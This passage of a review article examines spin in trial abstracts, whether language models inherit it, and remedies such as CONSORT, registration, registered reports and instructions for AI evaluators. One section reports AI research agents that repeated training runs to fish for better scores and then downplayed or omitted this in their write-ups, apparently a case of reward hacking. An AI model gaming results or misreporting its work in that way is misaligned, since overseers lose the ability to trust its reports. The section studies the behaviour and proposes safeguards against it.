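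Comparing both sizes of Med42 and OpenBioLLM with Llama 3, which they adapt, is more informative. In three of the four cases, the adapted model had a larger spin effect on the cancer abstracts than Llama 3 of the same size, by 0.43 to 0.77 points, and in the fourth the effect was unchanged. Inheritance predicts such increases, but they are small next to the 2.2-point difference between the two sizes of Llama 3, and 30 pairs of abstracts are too few to measure them precisely.

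The comparison between general and medical models settles little because it lacks a group of models that haven't read medical abstracts. General models have almost certainly read many, and the extra medical training may have consisted largely of exam questions or conversations, with few abstracts. Detection accuracy is also a poor measure of whether models inherit a susceptibility to spin from text, because more medical reading could make a model better at recognising spin when asked and, at the same time, more likely to accept it when rating a drug. The two groups could therefore have equal average accuracy whether inheritance is strong or absent.

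### Research agents that overstate their own results

AI agents that do research also write reports on it, and these reports can contain spin. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method. The benchmark was a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

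Both agents' write-ups implied success and combined what in medicine would be called selective reporting and hype. When progress stalled, the agents had repeated nearly identical training runs. This makes a good score by chance more likely, which is the same problem as measuring twenty outcomes and reporting the best. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both agents also overstated the novelty of their methods and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

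The agents' working notes make it unlikely that spin learned from text explains the repeated runs. Fable 5 described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it had recognised the problem that its write-up played down. Owen and Bye suspect reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by means that the task's designers did not intend. Training that rewards scores could teach this even if the model had never read a spun paper. The exaggerated novelty is harder to explain, because human authors also exaggerate novelty and the agents could have copied them. The case shows that current models can produce spin in their own reports, but it covers only two agents and one task and is weak evidence about where they learned it.

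### A verdict on each type

The verdicts in this table are inferences, because none of the studies above trained one model on spun text and a matching model on neutral text. Unless the table gives another source, the percentages come from the 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies that Lazarus and colleagues classified.

| Type of spin | Frequency in text | Does the abstract reveal it? | Direct evidence on models | Verdict (inference) |
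|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed equivalence or no effect | Equivalence 10%; no difference in 28 of 50 nonsignificant trials (Hemming and colleagues) | Yes, if it gives the interval | Models answered "no different" without any spun wording (McShane and colleagues) | Probably learned, perhaps from textbooks as well as abstracts |
| Extrapolation: wider claims | 9% | Usually, from the methods | Summaries broadened findings (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Probably learned; approval training probably adds to it |
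| Extrapolation: advice to use the treatment | 20% | Usually | Older models removed advice more often than they added it (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Doubtful as a writing habit |
| Causal wording | 53% | Yes, if it states the design | One printed example of a change from association to cause (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Plausible, because it is so common, but hardly tested |
| Hype | 26% | Yes | AI reviewers favour assertive wording (Li and colleagues); agents oversold novelty (Owen and Bye) | Probably learned as a style; its source is unclear |
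| Omitted harms | 27%, including harms played down | Only that harms are absent, not what they were | Every system missed seven planted omissions (Litvak) | Mostly missing information, with a learned part |
| Outcome switching | Unknown from abstracts alone | No | Small models could match planned and reported outcomes when given both (Ajdovec and colleagues) | Missing information |

The hypothesis holds best for claimed equivalence and outcome switching. Models claimed equivalence even when given only a few numbers, so neither spun wording nor a missing result can explain that error. For outcome switching, the abstract alone does not contain evidence of the switch.

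Extrapolation needs to be split into broadening a claim and recommending a treatment. Lazarus and colleagues' scheme includes both, but models do much more of the first. This may be because developers train chatbots to be careful with medical advice, which would suppress treatment recommendations even though the training text contains them. If so, how often a type of spin appears in the training text is a poor guide to how often it appears in a model's output.

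The frequency of causal wording is also weak evidence of what models learn about it. A model that has seen many examples might learn when verbs such as "reduces" are justified, or it might learn only that they are common in medical conclusions. We can't determine which from existing data.

Omitted harms fit the hypothesis least well. An evaluator can't recover the omitted figures, but it can detect that they are missing and lower its confidence in the drug. Whether it does so may well depend on what it has learned to expect. Most of the physiotherapy abstracts that Tier and colleagues coded did not mention adverse events, and a model trained on abstracts like these has little basis for treating the omission as unusual.

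Stock phrases can have the same effect. Yun and colleagues print two versions of the fulvestrant abstract, one of them rewritten to remove spin. Both contain the sentence "Both treatments were well tolerated", and neither gives a rate of side effects. A model could learn from such sentences that a claim of safety needs no numbers, and a test that uses these pairs would not detect this because the sentence is the same in both versions.

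### A training experiment

A direct test would vary only the training text. Researchers could copy an open model that has had only pretraining, then continue training each copy on abstracts of the same trials, with identical numbers but different conclusions. One copy would train on abstracts that claim equivalence from nonsignificant results. Another would train on abstracts with a correct conclusion, such as "the trial did not show a difference and does not rule out a worthwhile one". Others would train on mixtures in which a quarter, half or three-quarters of the conclusions are spun. If models learn the inference by imitation, the error rate should rise with the share of spun conclusions.

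The test questions should give only the numbers from trials that the model had not trained on. The model would classify each result as showing a difference between treatments, showing equivalence within a stated margin, or uncertain. Some trials should have confidence intervals narrow enough to support equivalence, because otherwise a copy that had only learned to answer "uncertain" would get a perfect score.

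The same design works for the other types of spin if each has its own pair of training sets. For causal wording, the sets would differ only in whether observational studies use "reduces" or "is associated with", and randomised trials would keep their causal verbs in both. For extrapolation, one set would restrict each conclusion to the patients studied. For hype, one set would add praise without evidence, and the test would be whether the model then adds praise to its own summaries. Testing on other specialties would show whether a habit spreads beyond the kind of trial in the training set.

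To test whether models learn from text to link bold wording with quality, researchers could attach invented citation counts to the training abstracts, giving the high counts to the bold abstracts in one set and to the cautious ones in another. If a model trained on the first set then scores bold wording higher and a model trained on the second scores it lower, the link comes from the text. To test approval training, researchers could have each model answer the questions before and after the same round of training on human preferences. In one version of that training, raters would see only the answers, and in the other they would also see the trial's full results.

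The hypothesis predicts a different result for omitted harms and outcome switching. Copies trained on complete and incomplete abstracts should be equally bad at identifying a switched outcome from the abstract alone, and both should improve when given the trial's registry entry. Copies trained on complete abstracts might point out missing harms figures more often, which would confirm that part of the problem is learned.

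The starting model would already have been trained on many spun abstracts, so the experiment could show that such text strengthens a habit but not how much of the existing habit came from it. Training small models from scratch on filtered text would avoid this problem, but they might be too weak to interpret a confidence interval. Researchers should also repeat each training run several times with the text in different random orders, because two copies trained on the same abstracts can differ by chance. Testing only one copy would not reveal this variation, even with thousands of questions.

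## Remedies that change the report

No evaluator can recover facts that an abstract leaves out. In medicine, reporting checklists and public registries of trial plans are meant to make authors supply those facts. Some journals go further and accept an article before its results exist. These measures could help both human readers and language models, but the evidence that they reduce spin is uneven.

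### Structured abstracts and CONSORT for Abstracts

CONSORT for Abstracts, a checklist from 2008, sets out what the abstract of a randomised trial should report. The abstract should name the primary outcome, give its result in each group, state the size of the difference with a measure of precision such as a confidence interval, and report important harms. An abstract that does all this leaves little room for selective reporting or omitted harms. The checklist does much less to prevent hype, extrapolation or claimed equivalence, because it requires only a "general interpretation of the results" in the conclusion.

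*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updates the guideline for full trial reports. The guideline now has 30 items, including a new section on open science that covers registration, protocols and data sharing. Authors should disclose any outcomes or analyses they had not planned and give their reasons. They should also say where readers can find the statistical analysis plan and how they assessed harms.

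The guidance that accompanies the new checklist discusses spin directly. EQUATOR Network's *1b. Structured Abstract* tells authors not to report only the secondary outcomes or subgroups that reached significance. EQUATOR Network's *29. Interpretation* calls for conclusions consistent with the results and warns against overly optimistic discussion sections. But these warnings are in the explanatory text, and the list of items for abstracts still has no entry about spin.

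Fixed headings don't guarantee that authors put the right information under them. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, examined 182 abstracts published between 2015 and 2021 in five leading journals. All five journals required structured abstracts, yet most abstracts lacked the information that readers need most:

| What the abstract reported | Abstracts (of 182) |
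|---|---|
| A clearly defined primary outcome | 10 |
| The primary result for each group | 13 |
| The size of the difference | 7 |
| The precision of that estimate | 7 |
| All three parts of the primary result | 4 |
| Harms | 6 |

Guo and colleagues then looked for spin in the 51 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome and found it in 40 (78%). The most common type in the conclusions was claimed equivalence, which appeared in 12.

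Their figures also show that a checklist can give credit for a spun conclusion. They judged that 154 of the 182 abstracts had a conclusion that agreed with the trial's results, so 28 failed that item. But 39 conclusions contained spin, so at least 11 of these passed. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that CONSORT is not an instrument for assessing quality, and these passes illustrate why.

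An abstract can therefore be complete without being honest. The fulvestrant abstract includes everything the checklist requires for the primary result: the median time to progression in each group, the hazard ratio and its confidence interval. It still concludes that the drug was "at least as effective" as its comparator.

There is little direct evidence on whether abstracts that follow the checklist contain less spin. *Reporting quality and spin in abstracts of randomized clinical trials* (Shaqman, Al-Abedalla and colleagues, 2020) scored abstracts of trials on how gum treatment affects cardiovascular health. Among the 14 abstracts eligible for spin analysis, those with higher checklist scores tended to have lower spin scores (correlation −0.517, P = 0.059). With so few abstracts, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to just above zero.

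Part of that correlation is also built into the scoring. Shaqman and colleagues counted it as spin when an abstract failed to identify its primary or secondary outcomes, as 11 of the 14 did. An abstract also loses a checklist point for not stating its primary outcome, so one omission could raise the spin score and lower the checklist score even if following the checklist had no effect on how authors worded their conclusions.

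The evidence that CONSORT improves completeness is stronger. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items. They note that this can't prove cause and effect, since journals that endorse guidelines may also have stricter editors.

More complete abstracts could reduce the harm from spin even if the conclusions stay the same. In Shinohara and colleagues' experiment, where every abstract reported the primary result, overstated conclusions did not make doctors rate the treatments as more beneficial. Models can benefit too. Once o1 had the full abstract, it corrected its misclassifications of the trials that Koechli and colleagues flagged.

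### Required fields for research that AI evaluates

The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be a short form that authors have to complete alongside the abstract. The form would hold the main result and its uncertainty in fixed fields, apart from the authors' description of them. For the fulvestrant trial, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Time to progression |
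| Question the trial was designed to answer | Is fulvestrant better than anastrozole? |
| Estimated difference | Hazard ratio 0.92 |
| Confidence interval | 0.74 to 1.14 |
| Noninferiority margin set in advance | None |
| Conclusion the numbers allow | No difference shown; a worthwhile advantage or a modest disadvantage remains possible |

Software could generate the last entry from the others. If the interval includes the value for no difference and the authors set no equivalence margin in advance, the software would mark any claim of equivalence as unsupported. It would need another field, for the smallest benefit that matters to patients, to distinguish an inconclusive trial from one that rules out a worthwhile effect. For a machine-learning paper, the form would also need the number of runs, including unreported ones.

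A researcher could test this proposed form by giving an AI evaluator pairs of spun and neutral versions, with and without the completed form, and checking whether the form reduces the effect of spin. Both versions in a pair should report the same facts. Otherwise, the form might reduce the effect only by supplying results that the spun version lacks.

Machine-learning research already has some reporting standards. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, introduced a checklist in 2021 on which authors state whether the claims in their abstract match the paper's contributions and whether they report error bars. The checklist covers both honesty and completeness, but authors assess their own work. STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, covers how developers report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, applies to clinical trials in which an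 AI system is part of the treatment.

These standards make claims easier to check, which is valuable in itself. The dental abstracts are a reason not to assume that the standards also make claims more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to compare the amount of spin in papers written with and without a standard, ideally with authors assigned at random.

### Trial registration

Investigators register a trial by entering its plan, including the primary outcome, in a public database with a date stamp. Since 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has had a policy of considering only trials that were registered before the first participant enrolled. Anyone can compare the published outcome with the registered one, which should deter outcome switching and make it harder to present a favourable secondary outcome as the main result.

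Registration has no such direct effect on wording. A team can find a nonsignificant result for its registered outcome, report it, and still call the treatment effective. Registration might increase this kind of spin if authors who can no longer switch outcomes overstate the disappointing result instead.

The acupuncture study, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, tested whether registration was associated with spin. Among trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, 27 of 52 registered trials (52%) had spin in the abstract's conclusion, compared with 17 of 26 unregistered trials (65%, P = 0.335). The article's statement that spin "was not associated with trial registration status" is too strong, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 36 percentage points less spin in registered trials to about 9 points more.

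The timing of registration matters too, because investigators who register late may already have seen some of their results. The article's abstract describes 135 of the 322 trials as prospectively registered, but that total includes trials registered late, and investigators had registered only 74 of those 135 before enrolment or within a month of its start. Spin was least common in prospectively registered trials (13 of 27), more common in those registered late (14 of 25) and most common in unregistered trials. One would expect this order if registration reduced spin, but the groups are too small to establish a trend.

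Guo and colleagues cite their own earlier survey of orthodontic trials, which found significantly less spin in registered trials. Neither survey can isolate the effect of registration. The registered acupuncture trials were larger and more often had sound randomisation, so their investigators may have been more careful in general.

### Outcome switching despite registration

Investigators often publish different outcomes from the ones they registered. *Trial registration as a safeguard* compared the two for 64 prospectively registered acupuncture trials and found that the primary outcome differed in 25 (39%). In 15 of those, the change favoured a significant result.

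The best overall estimate is similar. *Discrepancy review* cites meta-analyses of more than 6,000 publications, mostly in clinical medicine, which estimate that the average share of registered studies with a changed primary outcome is between 29% and 37% (confidence interval). The prediction interval, the range in which a new survey's result might fall, is much wider, at 10% to 68%.

*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found at least one inconsistency in the primary outcome in 33.4% of trials, and these trials reported larger treatment effects than the others. The difference remained after adjustment for funding and several measures of trial quality.

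*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that a discrepancy does not prove that the investigators were hiding something. They may have a good scientific reason to change an outcome, and CONSORT allows this if they disclose it. The problem is a change that readers don't know about, particularly one made after the investigators have seen the data.

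A registry entry has to specify how the outcome will be defined. Prieto and colleagues also describe a trial that researchers reanalysed using eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. If the investigators had registered only "bleeding", they could have reported either a large benefit or almost none without changing the registered outcome.

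### Comparing the registry with the paper

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that breached CONSORT, although all five journals were listed as endorsing it. The trials added an average of 5.4 undisclosed new outcomes each. They reported 76% of registered primary outcomes correctly, so many of the breaches concerned less important outcomes.

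Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*. Readers of an article may therefore never hear about a discrepancy, even when someone has found it.

Peer reviewers could catch the problem earlier by checking the trial's registry entry, but many don't. In *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, only a third of 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial manuscript said they had examined its entry. Many of the others found the entry difficult or inconvenient to access. Of the reviewers who found a discrepancy, 88.8% mentioned it in their comments.

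Giving reviewers easier access to registrations may not be enough, however. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) refers to a trial, with null results, in which journals sent registry details to reviewers. *Discrepancy review* tested the feasibility of a more demanding approach, in which a reviewer is assigned specifically to compare the manuscript with its registration.

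The work is slow. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial. A language model could make it fast enough to do for every paper. The small open models that Ajdovec and colleagues tested matched planned outcomes to reported ones with an accuracy of 0.90. Their F1 score, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of proposed matches that were correct, was 0.78. The older, specially trained models scored 0.87 to 0.90, but on easier data.

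An accuracy of 0.90 for single pairs would not be enough for a working tool. The models wrongly accepted about 7% of the pairs that did not match. Suppose a trial has dropped its planned outcome and reports ten others. If the errors were independent, the chance that the models would mistake at least one of the ten for the planned outcome would be

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

The tool would then miss about half of such switches. Real errors are probably not independent, and some outcomes are easier to tell apart than others, so half is only a rough estimate.

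Ajdovec and colleagues also had the models explain their decisions. More than half of the explanations were useful, but about one in ten contained invented information, so an editor would still have to check them against the documents. Ajdovec and colleagues suggest that larger models could read whole reports at once, and the registry entries and articles needed to test this are already public.

### Plans that AI agents log in advance

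For research by AI agents, the equivalent of registration is a plan that the agent files before it runs its experiments. The plan would specify the main measure, the data, the method for comparison, the number of runs and the rule for stopping. The computing platform would date-stamp the plan and release the test data only afterwards, so that the agent could not write a plan to match results it had already seen.

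Such a plan would have been useful in Epoch AI's test, where neither agent's write-up was open about its repeated training runs. If the plan had stated the number of runs, the extra ones would have been an obvious departure from it. The agents could still have done the extra runs, as long as they disclosed them and did not present the best score as typical.

Registration could work better for AI agents than it does for doctors, because a trial registry records only what investigators intended to do, while a computing platform can also record every run the agent makes. An evaluator could then compare the plan, the log and the paper. Lee and colleagues tested part of this by giving their AI judge the agents' code and experiment logs. Requiring agents to commit to a plan in advance is still a proposal. Its weakness is that experiments on a computer can be quick and cheap, so an agent with access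 to other machines could try many versions first and register only the one that worked.

As in the bleeding example, a plan that specifies only "accuracy on a standard benchmark" leaves the agent free to choose the benchmark, scoring rule and prompt. A plan should be exact enough for a program to calculate the main result from the log without any further choices.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and says that more than 300 journals now offer it. Researchers can add analyses later, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

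Registered reports should prevent outcome switching, because reviewers can compare the finished article with the planned outcome. They should also reduce the motive for every type of spin. Emerson and colleagues found that reviewers recommended the same study more often when it had a positive result. An author already promised publication gains less by making a nonsignificant result look positive.

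Most of the evidence comes from psychology, and it concerns how often studies report positive results. *Preregistration in practice* describes three comparisons, and *Registered reports* adds one from parapsychology, the study of claimed abilities such as extrasensory perception.

| Comparison | Format tested | Positive results with it | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
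| *Registered reports* | Early registered reports | 8.4% of tests | 28.4% of tests |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Any preregistration | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Any preregistration | 48% | 66% |

The parapsychology result is especially informative because most scientists believe that parapsychological effects do not exist. If those scientists are right, and the researchers used the usual significance threshold, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The 8.4% in registered reports is compatible with this (interval 4.0% to 16.8%), but the 28.4% in other papers is far above it.

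The gap was also smaller in the two comparisons that counted any preregistered study, meaning any study with a plan recorded in advance. That would make sense if a promise of publication does more than a plan alone. However, the comparisons sampled different studies, and the preregistered groups in Schäfer and Schwarz and in Toth and colleagues included some registered reports.

### The objection about which studies authors submit

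Authors choose which studies to submit as registered reports, and this could explain some of the difference. They might use the format for risky ideas, or for attempts to repeat findings they doubt, and publish their safer hypotheses in ordinary articles. Registered reports would then have fewer positive results even if the format didn't change how people do or report research.

A simple model shows how much this could explain. If t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, power is the chance that a study detects a true effect, and false hypotheses give a significant result 5% of the time, then

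share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

If the studies had 90% power, the 44% rate of positive results in registered reports would mean that about 46% of their hypotheses were true. Suppose authors saved better ideas for ordinary articles, and 80% of those were true. The expected rate of positive results in ordinary articles would then be 73%. The choice of studies could therefore account for a little over half of the gap between 44% and 96%, and selective publication or reporting would have to explain most of the rest. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true, 96% positive results would require 96% power, which few fields achieve.

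Lower-quality research doesn't seem to be the explanation. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour of methods and analysis, and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But this comparison has the same limitation, because careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format.

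A larger gap is that none of these comparisons counted spin. A journal can publish more nonsignificant results while authors go on describing them too favourably. PCORI received spun drafts even though publication was guaranteed. Researchers could measure how much spin remains by coding the abstracts of registered reports with the method of Boutron and colleagues. The right comparison group would be ordinary articles with nonsignificant primary outcomes.

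### Scoring a study before its results exist

An AI evaluator could use the same procedure by scoring the question and methods before the study begins and keeping that score whatever the result. Spin in the results or conclusion could not then affect the score. In Li and colleagues' experiment, how favourably a paper framed its evidence influenced AI reviewers more than any other feature, and a study plan does not yet have results to frame.

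Authors could still exaggerate a plan's novelty or scope, and exaggerating either one also affected scores in that experiment. *TASTE* found that models are also fairly poor at judging research that nobody has done yet. Having models score plans would therefore remove one source of error but rely more on a judgement they make badly. Human experts could instead choose which plans to accept, and a model could check afterwards whether the study followed the plan and whether its conclusion fits the main result.

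This is also a proposal, but it would be easier to test with AI agents than in medicine. Researchers could randomly assign agents to be rewarded either for getting a plan accepted and following it or for the evaluator's score of the finished paper. Both groups would work on the same questions, so a difference between them could not be due to agents choosing which studies to submit. Coders who did not know which group each paper came from would then count the instances of spin.

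## Remedies that change how the evaluator reads

Better abstracts depend on authors and journals, but anyone who uses an AI evaluator can change its instructions, which parts of a paper it reads, and in what order. These changes are easy to try, though some have little effect.

### Asking for less spin

Ghannad, Yang and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which medical editors sent some authors a short request aimed at spin in the abstract's conclusion. The request did not significantly reduce spin. Ghannad (2021), in *Suboptimal reporting practices in biomedical research*, describes the study as a field trial with the BMJ publishing group.

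A BMJ bulletin reported the trial under the title *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*. "Unsuccessful" is a fair description of a remedy that editors might have adopted, but a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, which takes a large trial to detect. If 60% of conclusions contained spin without the request and 50% with it, a trial would need about 385 manuscripts in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

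Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found that PCORI's authors responded adequately to specific objections for most reports. But those authors also had different incentives, so the contrast doesn't prove that specific objections work better than a general request.

Li and colleagues tested something similar on AI reviewers. They gave each reviewer a strict set of instructions as well as the standard set. Under the strict set, the reviewer had to start from a rating of 3 (reject), raise it only for concrete evidence, choose the lower of two ratings when in doubt, and avoid rewarding "polished writing, confident framing, or strong claims" without technical support. The table shows the average rating of the rewritten papers, then the gap between positive and negative rewrites.

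| | Standard instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.30 | 4.93 |
| Gap for evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gap for novelty | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Gap for scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Average gap for all six features | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The strict instructions lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not make the AI reviewers less sensitive to wording. The average gaps grew slightly, though the change in sensitivity varied between models and Li and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Papers also stayed in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86 between their average ratings under the two sets of instructions. The AI reviewers became harsher overall, much like the Japanese doctors with research experience.

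The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence about polished writing, because the strict instructions also changed the starting point and added several limits on high ratings. Reviewers could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so moving up one step could add one point or two, and this uneven scale may explain some of the growth in the gaps. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a low average score as evidence that an evaluator resists spin.

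### Telling the model about spin

Yun and colleagues tried more direct instructions with their 22 models. In one version, the prompt defined spin, stated whether the abstract contained it, and told the model to be more sceptical if it did. That statement was based on either the correct label or the model's own answer from the detection task. In another, the model had to answer yes or no to whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same response. The table shows the average spin effect on rated benefit.

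| Instructions | Cancer abstracts | Other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it with the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Rate it with the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Detect spin first, then rate | 1.14 | Somewhat reduced |

A simple calculation shows why the models' own labels helped less than the correct ones. Suppose the label "contains spin" lowers a score by d points compared with the label "does not contain spin". Correct labels then reduce the spin effect by d. With the model's own labels, the reduction is

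d × (share of spun abstracts flagged − share of neutral abstracts flagged)

When half of the abstracts are spun, the part in brackets equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The models' average accuracy was 67% on the cancer abstracts and 60% on the others, which gives 0.34 and 0.20. Their own labels should provide about a third of the benefit of correct labels on the first set and a fifth on the second. The actual reductions were about half on the first set and zero on the second, so the calculation is only rough. But it shows that a model gets no protection from its own labels if it flags every abstract, and only modest protection if its accuracy is modest.

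Asking models to detect spin before scoring the cancer abstracts reduced the spin effect more than giving them the correct label, which is surprising because their own detection was imperfect. Writing the answer immediately before the score may make a model more likely to use it. But Yun and colleagues found that the spin effect fell whether or not a model was good at detecting spin. If the step worked only by identifying spin, the effect should have fallen little in models that were poor at detecting it. Some models may instead have scored every abstract lower, which would push all their scores towards the bottom of the scale and leave less room for a difference between abstracts with and without spin.

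GPT-4o Mini's ratings of the colposcopy trial show how a difference can hide changes in both scores:

| Instructions | Spun version | Neutral version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit only | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Rate it with the model's own label | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Rate it with the correct label | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Detect spin first, then rate | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The correct label lowered both scores by a point, even though the neutral version was labeled as containing no spin. Merely mentioning spin seems to have made the model's ratings more pessimistic. Detecting spin first, however, lowered the spun version's score much more than the neutral version's in this example.

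When the models detected spin first, the spin effect on the cancer abstracts fell in all 22, but only five ended up below the clinicians' 0.71. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 2.50 to 0.87, while the medical model Med42 70B fell from 4.83 to 3.60. AlpaCare 7B overcorrected, going from 6.05 to −1.29, so it rated treatments as less beneficial when the abstract was spun. BioMedGPT 7B had a spin effect of exactly 0.00 with either kind of label, but a model that gave every abstract the same score would also get 0.00.

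### Why a specific check may work better

A general warning leaves the model to decide which sentences it applies to. The phrase "as effective as" in the fulvestrant abstract is neither polished nor boastful, so a warning about confident framing might not lead the model to flag it, and a model with inherited spin would accept it. Li and colleagues' strict instructions capped ratings at 3 for papers whose main claims lacked adequate support, but the model still had to judge whether the support was adequate.

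A specific check asks for something that the model can find in the text and that a person can verify. Yun and colleagues' question was a step in this direction, but "does this contain spin?" still calls for an overall judgement. For a trial, an evaluator could answer more exact questions before it gives a score:

1. What was the primary outcome?
2. How large was the difference, and what was its confidence interval?
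3. Does the interval include no difference?
4. Does it also include a benefit or harm that would matter to patients?
5. Did the investigators set a margin for equivalence or noninferiority in advance?
6. Does the conclusion claim more than these answers allow?

An evaluator that asks these questions about the fulvestrant abstract can catch both the claim that fulvestrant is "at least as effective" and the opposite error, "fulvestrant has no advantage". Telling a model to be sceptical pushes it towards the second error.

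These exact questions are a proposal. The two experiments above don't fairly compare general and specific instructions, because they used different models, texts and tasks. A proper comparison would test the same model on the same pairs with no warning, with a general warning, and with the six questions.

Good answers might still not change the score, as happened with the flaws that models named in *CausalT5k*. A developer could use the software check proposed earlier for claims of equivalence instead of relying on the model for the last step.

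### Withholding the results or the conclusion

Another approach is to remove the text that might sway the evaluator. In results-blind review, a reviewer judges the question and methods without seeing what the study found. Reviewers of registered reports do this before a study begins, but an evaluator can also do it with a finished paper if someone removes the results first. That person also has to edit the title, abstract and introduction, since authors often announce their findings there.

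Emerson and colleagues found that reviewers scored identical methods higher when the result was positive. Results-blind review would prevent this error, but judging whether the conclusion follows from the results still requires a second reading.

For the second reading, a user could show the evaluator the results but withhold the authors' conclusion. The evaluator would write its own conclusion and record a score before seeing the authors' version. A person could then look closely wherever the two conclusions differ greatly. The authors' conclusion may contain a caveat that the evaluator missed, so the evaluator should be able to revise its score, and the user should keep both scores.

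Removing the conclusion would leave much of the spin in place, because authors also spin the results section. The results in the fulvestrant abstract, for example, include the phrase "as effective as". To remove all the authors' phrasing, a user would have to reduce the results to numbers.

Withholding text protects against persuasive wording, but it doesn't supply missing facts, such as the deaths in the fulvestrant trial, or correct a faulty inference the model has inherited.

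Koechli and colleagues tested the conclusion alone but not the results without it. A researcher could score each pair of abstracts in three forms: in full, without the conclusion, and as numbers alone. If both abstracts in a pair contain the same facts, the drop in the spin effect at each step would show how much each layer of wording contributes.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

An evaluator can also keep the authors' claims and check them one at a time. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction, finds the relevant passages, tables and figures in the body, and scores how far the claim goes beyond them. The score runs from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clearly overstated one.

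To create training data, James and colleagues used eight language models to extract 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers, select the evidence for each claim, and score how overstated it was. The models scored each claim first from the paper alone and then with each of the paper's peer reviews. Adding a review raised the overstatement score by only 0.028 on average. Two human experts rated a sample of 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is encouraging, but 30 claims are too few for a precise estimate.

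Training on this data raised a small open model's agreement with the reference scores from 0.32 to 0.58, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the best untrained models tested reached 0.49. Finding the evidence was harder, and after training, the best system's first 20 results included only about 48% of the passages marked as relevant. An evaluator that misses the supporting passage could wrongly flag a claim as overstated, and one that misses a contrary result could fail to detect spin.

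In a case study, James and colleagues changed the wording of a claim while keeping the evidence fixed. The claim came from a paper on how a model's internal representations of sentences shift during training. A version that claimed to "formally prove" the shift scored 0.85, because the evidence was experimental and included no proof. A version that presented it as "one of several dynamics" suggested by the observations scored 0.1. Two versions in between scored 0.6 and 0.2.

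This system is rightly sensitive to wording, because it marks a confident claim as worse when the evidence doesn't support it. The AI reviewers in Li and colleagues' experiment tended to give confident papers higher scores. But the case study covers only one paper, and the system measures only overstatement, so an author could score well by hedging every claim until it meant almost nothing. An evaluator for medical trials would also need to penalise the claim that a treatment has no effect when the confidence interval is wide.

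The reference scores came from eight language models, so the trained system could repeat their errors. James and colleagues checked that no single model dominated the scores, but that check can't reveal an error that all eight make. The system also looks for evidence only inside the paper, so it can't detect a switched outcome or an unreported harm. James and colleagues advise treating a high score as a reason for closer human review, not rejection, which is sensible given the size of these errors.

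### Checklists as reading instructions

Medical students learn to appraise trials with checklists, and a model can follow the same ones. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, turned the CONSORT for Abstracts checklist into yes-or-no questions. They paired these questions with abstracts that experts had already graded, from trials on COVID-19 and on preventing depression in young people, to make 4,272 abstract-question pairs.

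The open model Mixtral-8x22B had the highest accuracy, 85%, when given five worked examples with explanations. More examples helped, and so did having the model write an explanation before its answer. Medical versions of general models did worse than the originals, perhaps because most questions involve finding information in the abstract and require little medical knowledge.

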